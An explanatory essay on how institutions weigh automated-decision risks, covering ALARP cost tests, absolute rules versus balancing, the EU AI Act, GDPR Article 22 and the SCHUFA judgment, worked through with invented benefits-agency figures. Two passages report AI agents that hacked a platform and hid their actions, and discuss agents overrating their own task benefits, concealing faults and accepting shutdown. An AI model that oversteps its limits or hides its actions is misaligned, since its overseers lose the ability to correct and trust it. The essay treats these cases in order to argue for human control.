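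Under plain cost-benefit analysis, which has no such margin, a measure is worthwhile only if its benefits at least equal its cost. The argument for this rule is that budgets are limited, so money spent on a measure that costs five times its benefit might have prevented more harm elsewhere. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP—What does it really mean?*, try to resolve the apparent conflict between this rule and gross disproportion.

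The precautionary principle favours caution when a new technology poses uncertain risks. A cautious agency that is unsure how much harm a technology could cause plans for the higher estimate. The principle is hard to apply when adopting the technology and postponing it both carry uncertain risks, as when postponing new software keeps people waiting for clerks to handle their cases.

### One safeguard under all four

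Suppose a supplier offers the invented benefits agency a further check that would cost €6 million a year and prevent 400 wrong decisions. The agency values the average harm from each wrong decision, including lost income, debt and distress, at €3,000. The check would therefore prevent €1.2 million of harm but cost five times as much, or €15,000 for each wrong decision prevented.

| Test | Most the agency would have to spend | Result |
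|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit | €1.2 million | Reject |
| ALARP, low risk to the public (factor 2) | €2.4 million | Reject |
| ALARP, high risk to the public (factor 10) | €12 million | Require |
| As far as technically feasible | No limit | Require |
| Precaution | Depends on the doubt about the estimates | Require if the harm could plausibly be much larger |

For the last row, suppose the agency cannot rule out that the check would prevent 1,200 wrong decisions, each causing an average of €6,000 in harm. The benefit could then be as high as €7.2 million, and a cautious agency would pay for the check.

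The two ALARP calculations give opposite results, so the outcome depends on whether a wrong benefit decision is treated as a low or a high risk. HSE developed its factors for deaths and injuries, and an agency that borrows them has to justify its own choice. It could use both factors, applying each to a different group of decisions. Suppose 100 of the 400 decisions leave someone with no income, at €9,000 of harm each, and the other 300 are underpayments that do €1,000 of harm each. The average harm is still €3,000. With a factor of ten for the first group and two for the second, the agency would have to spend up to €9.6 million, so it would buy the check.

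These results do not show whether €6 million would do more good elsewhere. In the earlier human review example, increasing the number of reviewers from ten to 104 fixed 10,000 more errors a year, before counting false corrections. At €60,000 a year per reviewer, that is about €560 per additional error fixed. An agency that has not hired those reviewers should do so first, then re-estimate how many errors the check would prevent.

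### Arguments about reasonableness

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the Parliament's draft because it let providers weigh costs openly. They take their account of reasonableness from the law of negligence. Courts in common-law countries consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what precautions cost, and how far precautions reduce the usefulness of the activity. The last factor matters because a safeguard can make the activity useless. For example, reducing the power of an electrosurgical device below the level at which it works would make it safer in one sense, but the device would no longer help the patient.

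Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the final Act as already containing a test of this kind, under which providers of high-risk systems must keep reducing risk until a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. Teichmann also links acceptable risk to the state of the art, which implies that a risk may stop being acceptable once someone finds a practical way to reduce it. This interpretation would make Article 9 workable, but the article does not contain the words "grossly disproportionate", so a court could read it more strictly.

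The EU's Court of Justice avoided a similar question when the Commission argued that Britain's "reasonably practicable" test breached European workplace safety law. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues note in *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence* that the court dismissed the case because the Commission had not clearly identified which standard Britain had failed to meet.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino take several objections to reasonableness seriously. People disagree about how much weight to give each factor, and some critics think judges use the "reasonable person" to disguise their own preferences. Under the AI Act, a company's technical staff usually make the first judgement, before anyone has used the system, and the company saves money if they resolve doubts in its favour. A rule to reduce risk as far as possible at least signals that regulators will not tolerate corner-cutting.

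They reply that companies make the same judgement under the strict rule, only less openly. Companies still stop reducing risk at some point, usually at the "state of the art", which in practice may mean whatever large technology companies do. In 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted because it was competing with OpenAI. Technical standards bodies could decide where to stop instead, but they have little experience of human rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest ALARP as a compromise, provided that doubts are resolved in favour of safety, regulators give guidance and the people affected have a say.

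Their reply is convincing about the strict rule, but it does not show that providers would weigh costs fairly. Fair weighing depends on whether outsiders can see the calculation. If the hypothetical agency publishes its figure of €3,000, a claimants' group can argue that it is too low, but no outsider can dispute a figure kept in a separate, private document.

### Two risks with the same average

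The 400 prevented decisions are an average, which doesn't show how errors are spread over time. Suppose the invented agency compares two faults that each cause an average of 2,000 wrong refusals a year. The first causes 2,000 every year. The second has a 5% chance each year of causing 40,000 at once, and otherwise causes none.

The second fault usually looks harmless. The chance that it causes no errors in ten years is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, and after such a run managers who judge by experience may relax other safeguards.

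The bad year causes more than 20 times the harm of an ordinary one. An appeals office that can handle 400 cases a week needs 100 weeks to clear 40,000. Suppose half of these people wait so long that they lose their homes or fall into expensive debt, and the harm to each of them rises from €3,000 to €9,000.

| | 2,000 every year | 5% chance of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong refusals a year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
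| Chance of a year with none | 0% | 95% |
| Harm in a bad year | €6 million | €240 million |
| Average harm a year | €6 million | €12 million |

This changes the assessment of the €6 million check, which could prevent an average of 400 wrong refusals a year by cutting the chance of a bad year from 5% to 4%. That one-point reduction is worth €2.4 million (1% of €240 million), so the check now costs two and a half times its benefit instead of five times. The €240 million also does not include the strain on housing offices and charities.

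Even a better average can make a disaster look small. HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, the explosion would do about £37 million of harm, but the average benefit of eliminating the risk is only £9,283 over the plant's life. If that benefit is multiplied by ten, the company might have to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

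Institutions can deal with this by setting a separate limit for extreme events. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. Bank regulators use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. For the worst 5% of years, this average would be 2,000 wrong refusals for the agency's first fault and 40,000 for the second. The agency might, for instance, accept no more than a 1% yearly chance of wrongly refusing over 10,000 people in the same month. It would then apply the cost tests only to systems that meet this limit.

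A limit for each agency still does not cover the risk that agencies share. If 20 agencies have separate software, each with an independent 5% chance of a bad year, about one will fail in an average year and the others can lend it staff. If all 20 use the same model, there is a 5% chance each year that it fails everywhere at once and causes 800,000 wrong refusals. Each agency sees the same 5% in both cases and may accept it in good faith, so somebody has to add up the risks that separate institutions have accepted.

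### Harm that nobody can undo

Whether the agency should wait for better evidence depends partly on whether it can reverse the harm that occurs in the meantime. If it buys the check for a year and the check works badly, it can cancel the contract, having lost at most €6 million. If it waits a year and then finds that it needed the check, some people will have suffered losses that it cannot reverse, such as an eviction, even if it refunds them. Waiting is therefore easier to defend for small underpayments than for refusals that leave people without an income. The case for buying the check now is weaker if that decision is also hard to undo, for example because it requires a ten-year contract.

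### Poor estimates

HSE expects an organisation that rejects a measure because of its cost to test how much that decision depends on its assumptions. Some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the cost exceeds the limit by a smaller factor than this, HSE does not find the case for rejection compelling unless the organisation has already used the most cautious value. In the invented case, the check costs five times its benefit, which is only two and a half times the limit for low public risks. Even under that limit, the agency would not have a strong case for rejecting the check.

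The agency can handle the doubt by first calculating how many wrong decisions the check would have to prevent. If each wrong decision does €3,000 of harm, the check would have to prevent 2,000 a year to pass plain cost-benefit analysis, 1,000 with a factor of two, and 200 with a factor of ten. The agency then needs to know only whether the true number is above or below each threshold. It could try the check on a fifth of its claims for a year, for about €1.2 million. If the trial prevents 80 wrong decisions, the figure for all claims is probably between 310 and 490. That range is precise enough to show that the check passes only with a factor of ten, provided the €3,000 estimate is sound.

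Trials are less informative for AI agents, whose behaviour can drift as they work (Reed, Austria and colleagues, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026). A failure rate from last year's trial may not hold this year, so the agency should allow a wider margin and repeat the trial more often.

### People who had no say

Claimants did not choose the software and cannot take their claims to another agency. If the agency rejects the check, taxpayers save €6 million and claimants bear the errors. HSE allows for this kind of difference by setting its upper limit for a tolerable risk of death at one in 1,000 a year for workers, but one in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom somebody else imposes the risk.

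The hypothetical agency could make a similar allowance by counting each euro of harm to a claimant as two. The check would then cost two and a half times its benefit. But the choice of weight is political, and officials have no special expertise in it. They can at least ask a panel of claimants to examine the estimates before the decision. The panel may notice harms that the agency overlooked, such as the interest on a payday loan that someone took out while waiting for an appeal.

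### Comparison with clerks

Software that makes mistakes may still be better than the people it replaces. Article 9 of the AI Act does not explicitly require this comparison, and Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. Without one, an agency could reject software because of its visible errors and keep a worse manual process whose errors nobody has counted.

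Suppose clerks at the invented agency used to get 3% of decisions wrong and took six weeks over each one, whereas the software gets 2% wrong and takes one week. One claimant in ten has no other income, and each week of waiting does that person €100 of harm.

| Harm in a year | Clerks | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong decisions, at €3,000 each | €90 million | €60 million |
| Waiting, for 100,000 people with no other income | €60 million | €10 million |
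| Average harm from a rare mass failure | not estimated | €12 million |
| Total | at least €150 million | €82 million |

The clerks can still all fail at once, because head office can send them all the same wrong instruction. The Dutch tax office's all-or-nothing rule, for example, did not depend on software.

The figures are a good reason to use the software, but not to leave out a safeguard. The agency can run the software with or without the €6 million check, and the clerks' old error rate is the same either way. The agency could also let the software approve claims and have clerks decide the possible refusals, so the manual process is not the only alternative.

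The agency can make the comparison fair by having clerks and software decide the same 10,000 claims, then asking senior staff to establish the right answers without knowing who decided what. Error rates of 3% and 2% would give 300 and 200 mistakes, a difference too large to be due to chance. The agency should also compare results for particular groups, because the software might do better overall but much worse for people with several part-time jobs, whose irregular pay experienced clerks know how to interpret.

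### What a safeguard costs the people it protects

So far, the example has counted only the check's €6 million financial cost. Suppose the check also delays 20,000 valid claims by two weeks, with an average harm of €50 per claim. That adds €1 million of harm, and whether the check is justified depends on where the agency includes that harm in the calculation.

If it adds the €1 million to the cost, the total is €7 million, or 5.8 times the benefit. That is below a factor of ten, so the check is still required. If it subtracts the €1 million from the benefit instead, only €200,000 of benefit is left. The cost is then 30 times the benefit, so the check is rejected under the same factor.

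HSE's checklist lets an organisation count only its own costs, not costs to the public. This stops a factory from exaggerating the case against a safety measure. At the agency, however, the check delays the same claimants it is supposed to protect. Subtracting the harm from that delay from the check's benefit is more accurate, because it shows how much better off claimants would be overall.

Safeguards can also cause wrongful refusals. If the check asks for an extra document, and one in 100 of the delayed claimants gives up, 200 people with valid claims get nothing. This adds €600,000 of harm, so the check does claimants more harm than good. Even a provider that must reduce risk as far as technically feasible would have no reason to install the check, because it would increase the risk.

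### The record of accepted risk

Article 9 requires providers to document their risk management, review it regularly and take account of data from the system's use. An agency that uses the system needs its own record of the risks it has accepted. Suppose the invented agency finds that the check delays 20,000 valid claims but causes no wrongful refusals, and decides against buying it. The record might look like this:

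| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk accepted | About 400 wrong decisions a year that the check would have prevented |
| Owner | The director of benefits, by name |
| Reasons | The check would cost €6 million and leave claimants only €200,000 better off, after counting delays |
| Evidence | A year's trial on 200,000 claims; estimates of harm that a claimants' panel has reviewed |
| Expiry date | 12 months after the decision |
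| Events that reopen it | A version of the check that delays fewer than 12,000 valid claims; evidence that the average harm exceeds €4,000; a change in the software or the tax records; a serious incident |

The two figures in the last row are the points at which the check would cost ten times its benefit and so meet the agency's chosen test. Calculating them in advance makes it harder for managers to ignore them later. If the record also lists each assumption, changing an assumption, as Silicon Valley Bank did in its risk model, reopens the decision.

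The owner of the risk should be someone with the authority to buy the safeguard. A committee can advise, but unless a specific person accepts the risk, no one in particular has to explain it to a claimant. The record should also include the arguments of staff who disagreed. After a disaster, people tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. A dated record lets a court or an auditor judge the decision by what the agency knew at the time, including the warnings it received.

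Reed and colleagues describe an incentive against keeping good records. An organisation that monitors its systems closely produces evidence that regulators can use against it, while one that monitors little can plead ignorance. Regulators can weaken this incentive by treating a missing record as more serious than an honest estimate that proved wrong.

The agency also has to decide what happens if nobody renews the record before it expires. If the acceptance simply continues, managers can keep a risk for years by doing nothing. A safer default is to stop the software from issuing the kind of refusal the record covers and send those claims to clerks until the owner makes a new decision.

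## Choosing between absolute rules and case-by-case balancing

An agency is balancing when it weighs the benefits of a use against its harms case by case, as when it accepts a risk because a safeguard would cost too much. An absolute rule forbids or requires something regardless of the benefits of an exception. Suppose a benefits agency could catch more fraud by letting its software stop payments without a clerk's approval. Managers who balance would compare the money saved with the harm to people wrongly cut off, and they may allow automatic stops for only some payments. They would not make this comparison under an absolute rule against automatic stops.

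### Black against Harlan

American Supreme Court justices argued over the two methods in *Konigsberg v. State Bar* (1961). Raphael Konigsberg refused to tell California's bar examiners whether he had belonged to the Communist Party, and they denied him a license to practice law. The Court upheld their decision by five votes to four, although the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech.

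Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the majority, denied that freedom of speech and association were "absolutes". He decided that California's interest in vetting its lawyers outweighed the chance that questions about their political associations would deter people from joining political groups. Justice Hugo Black answered that the men who drafted the Bill of Rights "did all the 'balancing' that was to be done in this field". If judges balance again, they can take away the protection whenever the government's reasons look strong.

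Black had also criticised how the Court weighed competing interests. Dissenting in *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), he complained that the majority had weighed one man's interest in silence against the nation's interest in self-preservation, and had left out everyone else's interest in joining organisations without fear of later punishment. An agency makes the same mistake if it compares one claimant's loss of privacy with the savings from checking a million people.

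An absolute rule also has a weakness, because somebody must decide what it covers. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), Harlan's opinion protected a man who had worn an obscene anti-draft slogan in a courthouse. Black joined a dissent that treated this as mainly conduct, which Black's absolute rule did not protect.

In 1968 the legal scholar Melville Nimmer described a middle course that he called definitional balancing. A court weighs the interests once for a whole class of cases and states the result as a rule. For example, American public officials cannot win libel damages unless the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Judges apply that rule without weighing free speech against reputation each time. This method suits software because people must settle most of its instructions before the cases arrive.

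### Alexy's weight formula

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries balance by asking whether a measure is proportionate. It must have a legitimate aim and help to achieve it, and no milder measure may work as well. Judges then weigh the interference with a right against the importance of the aim. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, expressed this last step as a formula in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003):

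*W* = (*I*<sub>1</sub> × *A*<sub>1</sub> × *R*<sub>1</sub>) / (*I*<sub>2</sub> × *A*<sub>2</sub> × *R*<sub>2</sub>)

*I*<sub>1</sub> is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and *I*<sub>2</sub> is how seriously the aim would suffer without the measure. *A* is the abstract importance of the right or the aim, and *R* is the reliability of the evidence about the effect on each. Alexy scores seriousness as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious), and reliability as 1 (certain), ½ (plausible) or ¼ (not evidently false). If *W* is above 1, the measure is disproportionate. If it equals 1, the legislature may choose.

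Suppose the invented agency wants to read all its claimants' bank transactions to find undeclared income. The interference with privacy would be serious and certain. Missing the income would be a moderate loss, and it is only plausible that bank data would reveal much more than tax records do. If privacy and preventing fraud are equally important in the abstract, *A* cancels out.

| Measure | Interference with privacy | Loss without the measure | *W* |
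|---|---|---|---|
| Read all transactions | 4 × 1 | 2 × ½ | 4 |
| Read all transactions, after a successful trial | 4 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Check only the balance, after a successful trial | 2 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 1 |

With better evidence, the first plan is still impermissible, but a milder version becomes permissible. The formula makes it easy to see which judgement produced the result, but people still have to make that judgement. A minister who rated undeclared income as a serious loss would get a tie in the second row.

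### Rights that are not for trade

Some philosophers object to weighing rights against other interests. Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), described rights as trumps that individuals hold against the general welfare. If reading bank transactions violates claimants' rights, the agency cannot justify it on the grounds that everyone else would pay slightly less tax. Dworkin did allow the government to override a right to protect other people's rights or to prevent a catastrophe, so his trumps are weaker than absolute rules.

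Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even protecting rights. If a mob will kill and burn unless officials punish a man they know to be innocent, officials who wanted to minimise rights violations would punish him. A side constraint forbids this, because he is not a resource for other people's purposes. Nozick left open whether a constraint gives way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". A benefits agency could not rely on that possible exception, because a shortfall in its fraud savings is not a catastrophe.

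Stavros Tsakyrakis raised a similar objection against the courts in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009). He denied that judges can measure rights and public interests on a common scale, and he thought that weighing them lets in reasons that should not count. In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Austria's seizure of a satirical film to protect the religious feelings of Catholics in Tyrol. Tsakyrakis thought that weighing those feelings hid the moral question of whether offence is a reason to silence anybody.

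Kai Möller replied in *Proportionality: Challenging the Critics* (2012) that balancing need not mean measuring. A judge who concludes that one interest outweighs another may be reporting the result of a moral argument, which can include the claim that offence doesn't count. This answer works well for judges who publish their reasons, but less well for an official who enters a 2 or a 4 on an assessment form, because the number can replace the argument. An agency that balances should therefore list the benefits it will not count, and do so before it knows how large they are.

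### What rules and standards cost

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of rules and standards, leaving the moral question aside. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 90 km/h. Under a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, drivers and judges decide much of the content themselves. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more each time someone applies them, so rules cost less overall when the same situation comes up often.

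Suppose the invented agency can research and write a rule for €500,000 and apply it for €10 a claim, while weighing each claim separately costs €60. The rule pays for itself after 10,000 claims, about 1% of a year's total. A rule for an unusual hardship request that arrives 50 times a year would take 200 years to pay for itself.

A rule in Kaplow's sense need not be absolute, since a speed limit with an exception for ambulances is still a rule. Kaplow pointed out that rules misjudge cases because they are simple, and a rule with 50 exceptions can be as accurate as a standard. Applying such a rule with software takes almost no effort, but people still have to think of the exceptions, and claimants have to understand them.

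### When a ban works better

Case-by-case balancing requires an estimate of the expected harm, and for extreme losses nobody has a reliable one. Suppose an automated payment system brings €10 million a year in benefits but could do €20 billion of damage in a rare failure. The system is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of failure is below one in 2,000. Suppose engineers estimate the chance at one in 10,000, which makes the expected loss €2 million a year. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the expected loss is €20 million a year and the system does more harm than good. It would take about 6,000 years of operation without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below one in 2,000.

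Alexy's formula does not help here, because a serious harm with weak evidence scores 4 × ¼ = 1, the same as a light harm that is certain. But the argument for a ban holds only if doing without the system is safe. A bank that turned off automatic blocking of suspicious payments might expose itself to a theft as large as the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

Exceptions also tend to spread. In 2008 Poole Borough Council in England secretly watched a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. It relied on the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, a surveillance law better known for its use against terrorists and serious criminals. A tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful, and Parliament eventually tightened the law, requiring councils to get a magistrate's approval from 2012. We can't tell from one case how often exceptions spread like this.

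The danger is greater with an AI agent, because the agent itself may judge whether an exception applies. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that in July 2026 roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done. An agent allowed to cross a limit when the benefits are large enough could overrate the benefit of finishing its own task.

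Bans can also be easy to check. If the invented agency forbids software to close claims, an auditor can search the database for claims closed without a clerk's name, though this won't show whether the clerk read the file. To check whether managers balanced well, the auditor has to reconstruct their estimates and the alternatives they rejected. A ban loses this advantage if it depends on something hard to observe. For example, under the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems, a regulator has to show that the system materially distorted people's behaviour and caused or was likely to cause significant harm.

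Randolph and Rotenberg cite American product bans as a precedent in *The AI Red Line Challenge* (2024). Regulators banned lawn darts in 1988 after only a few deaths. They also argue that an impact assessment has real consequences only if it can end in a refusal. That point applies to any institution, but the lawn dart comparison is less useful because families could easily play another game, whereas an agency that gives up its software needs hundreds of clerks.

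The argument from rights does not depend on uncertainty. One factor in the Dutch tax office's risk model was whether applicants had Dutch nationality. Suppose nationality did help predict errors, and using it would save a hypothetical agency €5 million a year. An agency that decides by balancing will accept the practice if the savings are large enough. Under a ban, claimants know that a budget crisis won't lead the agency to use their nationality. As critics can point out, the agency already trades people's interests against money when it decides how many reviewers to hire. But missing an error in someone's case for lack of staff is different from singling her out because it saves money.

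### What a ban gets wrong

A ban applies to harmless cases as well as harmful ones. Suppose a benefits agency forbids its software to refuse any claim. Clerks must then make all 200,000 refusals a year themselves, at half an hour each, which takes about 63 full-time staff. If 180,000 of these claims come from people who earn several times the income limit, 56 of the 63 clerks will spend the year refusing claims that are clearly ineligible.

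A ban on software refusing claims may also miss the harm it was meant to prevent, because a claimant whose claim is suspended indefinitely still gets no money. The agency could define the ban by its effect and prohibit software from leaving anyone unpaid for more than a week. That would cover suspensions, but inspectors would then have to find out why each payment was late.

A ban can give up large benefits in the cases where people most want an exception, such as when live facial recognition might find an abducted child. Police will be tempted to break the ban if it has no exception for such cases, but lawmakers who add one have to decide how similar another case must be to qualify.

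### Article 5 and police use of facial recognition

National Law Review describes the prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act as "solid walls" that apply regardless of safeguards. Several of them nevertheless contain exceptions or questions of degree. The ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools has an exception for medical and safety reasons, and it does not cover fatigue, so an employer may still use a camera that notices when a lorry driver is tired. The ban on social scoring covers treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to a person's behaviour, so a regulator may have to balance before knowing whether the ban applies. (It binds companies too, although National Law Review describes it as a limit on public authorities.)

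The police provisions combine the two methods most thoroughly. The Act generally forbids police to use real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. It permits three purposes, where use is strictly necessary:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
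- finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the member state must have passed a law that allows such use, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case police may start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours and delete the data if they don't get it. Before acting, police must weigh the harm that could follow if they don't use the system against the consequences for everyone whose rights it affects. The legislature decided which purposes could justify the practice, and left police and judges to weigh each case within those limits.

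The ban does not cover police who record a crowd and search the footage later. The Act treats these later searches as a high-risk use with lighter conditions. Its definition of "real-time" includes short delays, to stop police from evading the ban by pausing briefly, but it does not say how long a short delay can be.

The new ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent also raises a question of degree. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* summarises spring 2026 drafts in which the ban covered both systems designed to produce such images and systems whose functions and weak guardrails made this misuse reasonably foreseeable. Under that wording, the maker of a general image generator would have to judge how strong its guardrails must be, much as it would under a case-by-case standard.

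### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation sets a presumption against making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects solely by automated means. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency would normally need a law that authorises its automated decisions. If an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and contest the decision themselves.

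Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an obvious loophole that the EU's Court of Justice narrowed in December 2023. A woman had been unable to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, gave the lender a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the company answered only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she would be entitled to an explanation only from the lender, which could not give one. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they do not object.

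The judgment matters to any agency that buys scores. Suppose a company sells an agency a fraud score, and clerks suspend payments after seeing it. The Court set no percentage for when a decision draws strongly on a score, and frequent agreement with the score proves little. The agency could take 200 closed files and show each file to two clerks, attaching a high score to one copy and a low score to the other. If clerks suspend payments in 90% of the files with high scores and 10% of the same files with low scores, the score largely determines the decision. The Court's test covers more harmful arrangements than a literal reading of "solely" would, but it gives companies less certainty, as standards usually do.

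In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objected in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because a company had built its business on it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and the German article *Datenschutz-Reform* both report that the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the change from its first draft. EDRi welcomed that decision.

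The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* explains that talks between the two can begin only after Parliament has done so. In the meantime, Article 22 remains in force as the Court interpreted it.

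Another part of the package shows how lawmakers can favor one side in a balancing test without abolishing it. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" to process personal data must now define the interest, prove that the processing is necessary, and weigh the interest against people's rights. The Commission proposed a clause stating that developing and operating AI may serve such an interest. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* warns that this would settle in advance part of what each company is supposed to prove, even though the wording of the test would not change.

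### What it means for humans to keep control

In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants human control "at every level" of AI development.

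The word "always" makes this an absolute rule, but its effect depends on what counts as control. If a person had to approve every decision, the rule would forbid most automated decision-making or reduce approval to a signature. Burnham's own list of guardrails includes a more workable test, under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. An institution can turn that into a number by deciding how many wrong decisions it will tolerate before someone stops the system. If the invented agency sets the limit at 1,000, the time it has depends on the fault:

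| Fault | Wrong decisions an hour | Time until 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses every claim | 400 | 2.5 hours |
| Software wrongly refuses an extra 1% of claims | 5 | 200 working hours, or five weeks |
| AI agent sends 20 wrong payments a second | 72,000 | 50 seconds |

Staff could catch the first fault in time, and monthly random audits might catch the second. Only a preset automatic limit can stop the third, so people keep meaningful control of the payments if they understand that limit, have tested it and can change it. If a supplier chose the limit and the agency's managers don't know what it is, the managers have no real control, even if the agent has never failed.

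The calculation assumes that the stop works and that the agent's records are accurate. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If an agent might hide its actions, an institution cannot calculate how long it would take to notice a fault. It then makes sense to have an absolute rule that the agent gets no access to payments until the agency has shown that it can detect a fault and stop the agent.

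Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models, published in September 2026, combines absolute rules with case-by-case balancing. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) describes two sets of rules that neither customers nor users can override. Absolute Constraints prohibit help with weapons capable of mass harm and similar dangers, and Human Control Requirements require a model to accept interruption, correction and shutdown. For most other requests, the model weighs the likelihood, severity and reversibility of harm against the downside of refusing a legitimate request. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model that cannot finish a task without breaking a rule must fail the task.

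An absolute duty to accept shutdown is reasonable as long as nobody can verify the model's judgement. Stopping a system can itself do harm, but the people who order the stop can still weigh that harm. The rule only prevents the model from overruling them.

Microsoft has not yet trained any model on its AI code of conduct. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that the company concedes that written objectives alone cannot ensure that models behave as intended, and that it accepts some loss of capability for the sake of control. The company also acknowledges that some authorised organisations, for example in national security, may need capabilities that are not allowed in ordinary settings. Those exceptions will need firm limits of their own to keep them from spreading.

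### Choosing a method for a particular use

The choice should start with an exact description of what the software would do and to whom. "Using AI against fraud" is too broad, because it could mean sorting files for a clerk or cutting off someone's income. The agency can then put four questions to each use:

| Question | Favours a ban | Favours a presumption with narrow exceptions | Favours balancing |
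|---|---|---|---|
| Does it wrong people even when it works? | Yes | No | No |
| How bad is the worst plausible harm? | Extreme or irreversible | Serious, but short if someone acts quickly | Limited and mostly reversible |
| How good is the evidence on failures? | Too weak to use | Good for certain kinds of case | Good |
| How many harmless cases would a ban catch? | Few | Some, which the agency can describe in advance | Most |

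A "yes" to the first question settles the matter. If the other answers conflict, as they may, the agency can sensibly start with a presumption, because it can gather evidence from the exceptions before widening or abolishing them.

Scoring claimants by nationality wrongs people even if the scores are accurate, so a benefits agency should ban it. The ban should cover close substitutes such as place of birth, but it should not stop auditors from using nationality to test for bias where the law allows this. Postcodes can also reveal ethnic origin, but the agency needs them to calculate rent support. Instead of banning them, it has to compare results between groups and judge whether any difference has a good explanation.

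A benefits agency should normally let only a clerk stop a payment on suspicion of fraud, because a wrongly stopped payment can leave someone without food within days. But if criminals are stealing claimants' identities and redirecting their payments, the agency could let its software hold a payment for up to three working days when ten or more claimants' money suddenly starts going to the same new bank account. The payment would go out automatically unless a clerk confirmed the suspicion in that time. Suppose 300 of the year's 12,000 suspicions fit this description, and 30 of those have an innocent explanation, such as a hostel that manages its residents' money. The people in those 30 cases would wait at most three working days, and clerks would handle the other 11,700 suspicions. To keep the exception from spreading, the agency can publish the number of holds and end the exception each year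 unless someone makes the case for renewing it. In the EU, it may also need a law that authorises the holds under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Balancing is appropriate for automated approvals because most are correct, the agency can recover some of the money it pays by mistake, and a ban would keep many eligible people waiting. The agency can do the balancing once for each type of claim. Suppose the software wrongly approves 0.5% of claims from people with one job, at an average overpayment of €600. That loses €3 a claim, far less than the €19 it costs to have a clerk spend half an hour on the file. For people with several part-time jobs, it wrongly approves 6%, at an average of €900, or €54 a claim. Paying a clerk to handle these claims is worthwhile if she prevents more than about 35% of that loss, or somewhat less if the agency also counts the distress of claimants who later have to repay.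 The agency can then make a rule that software approves claims from people with one job and clerks decide the rest, and recalculate when the error rates change.

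## Dividing the power to approve, inspect and stop

Whether an institution bans a use, allows exceptions or weighs each case separately, somebody has to approve the software, inspect it once it is running and stop it if it fails. A government can give one body final authority over all three, or divide the powers among several bodies that check one another. How well a division works depends on how many overseers have to agree to block a system, and on whether they use different evidence.

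### Three overseers and three voting rules

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how the structure of an organisation combines the mistakes of the people in it. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with a "polyarchy", in which one approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, which approve a project if at least *k* of their *n* members vote for it. If each member independently approves a project with probability *p*, the chance that the committee approves it is

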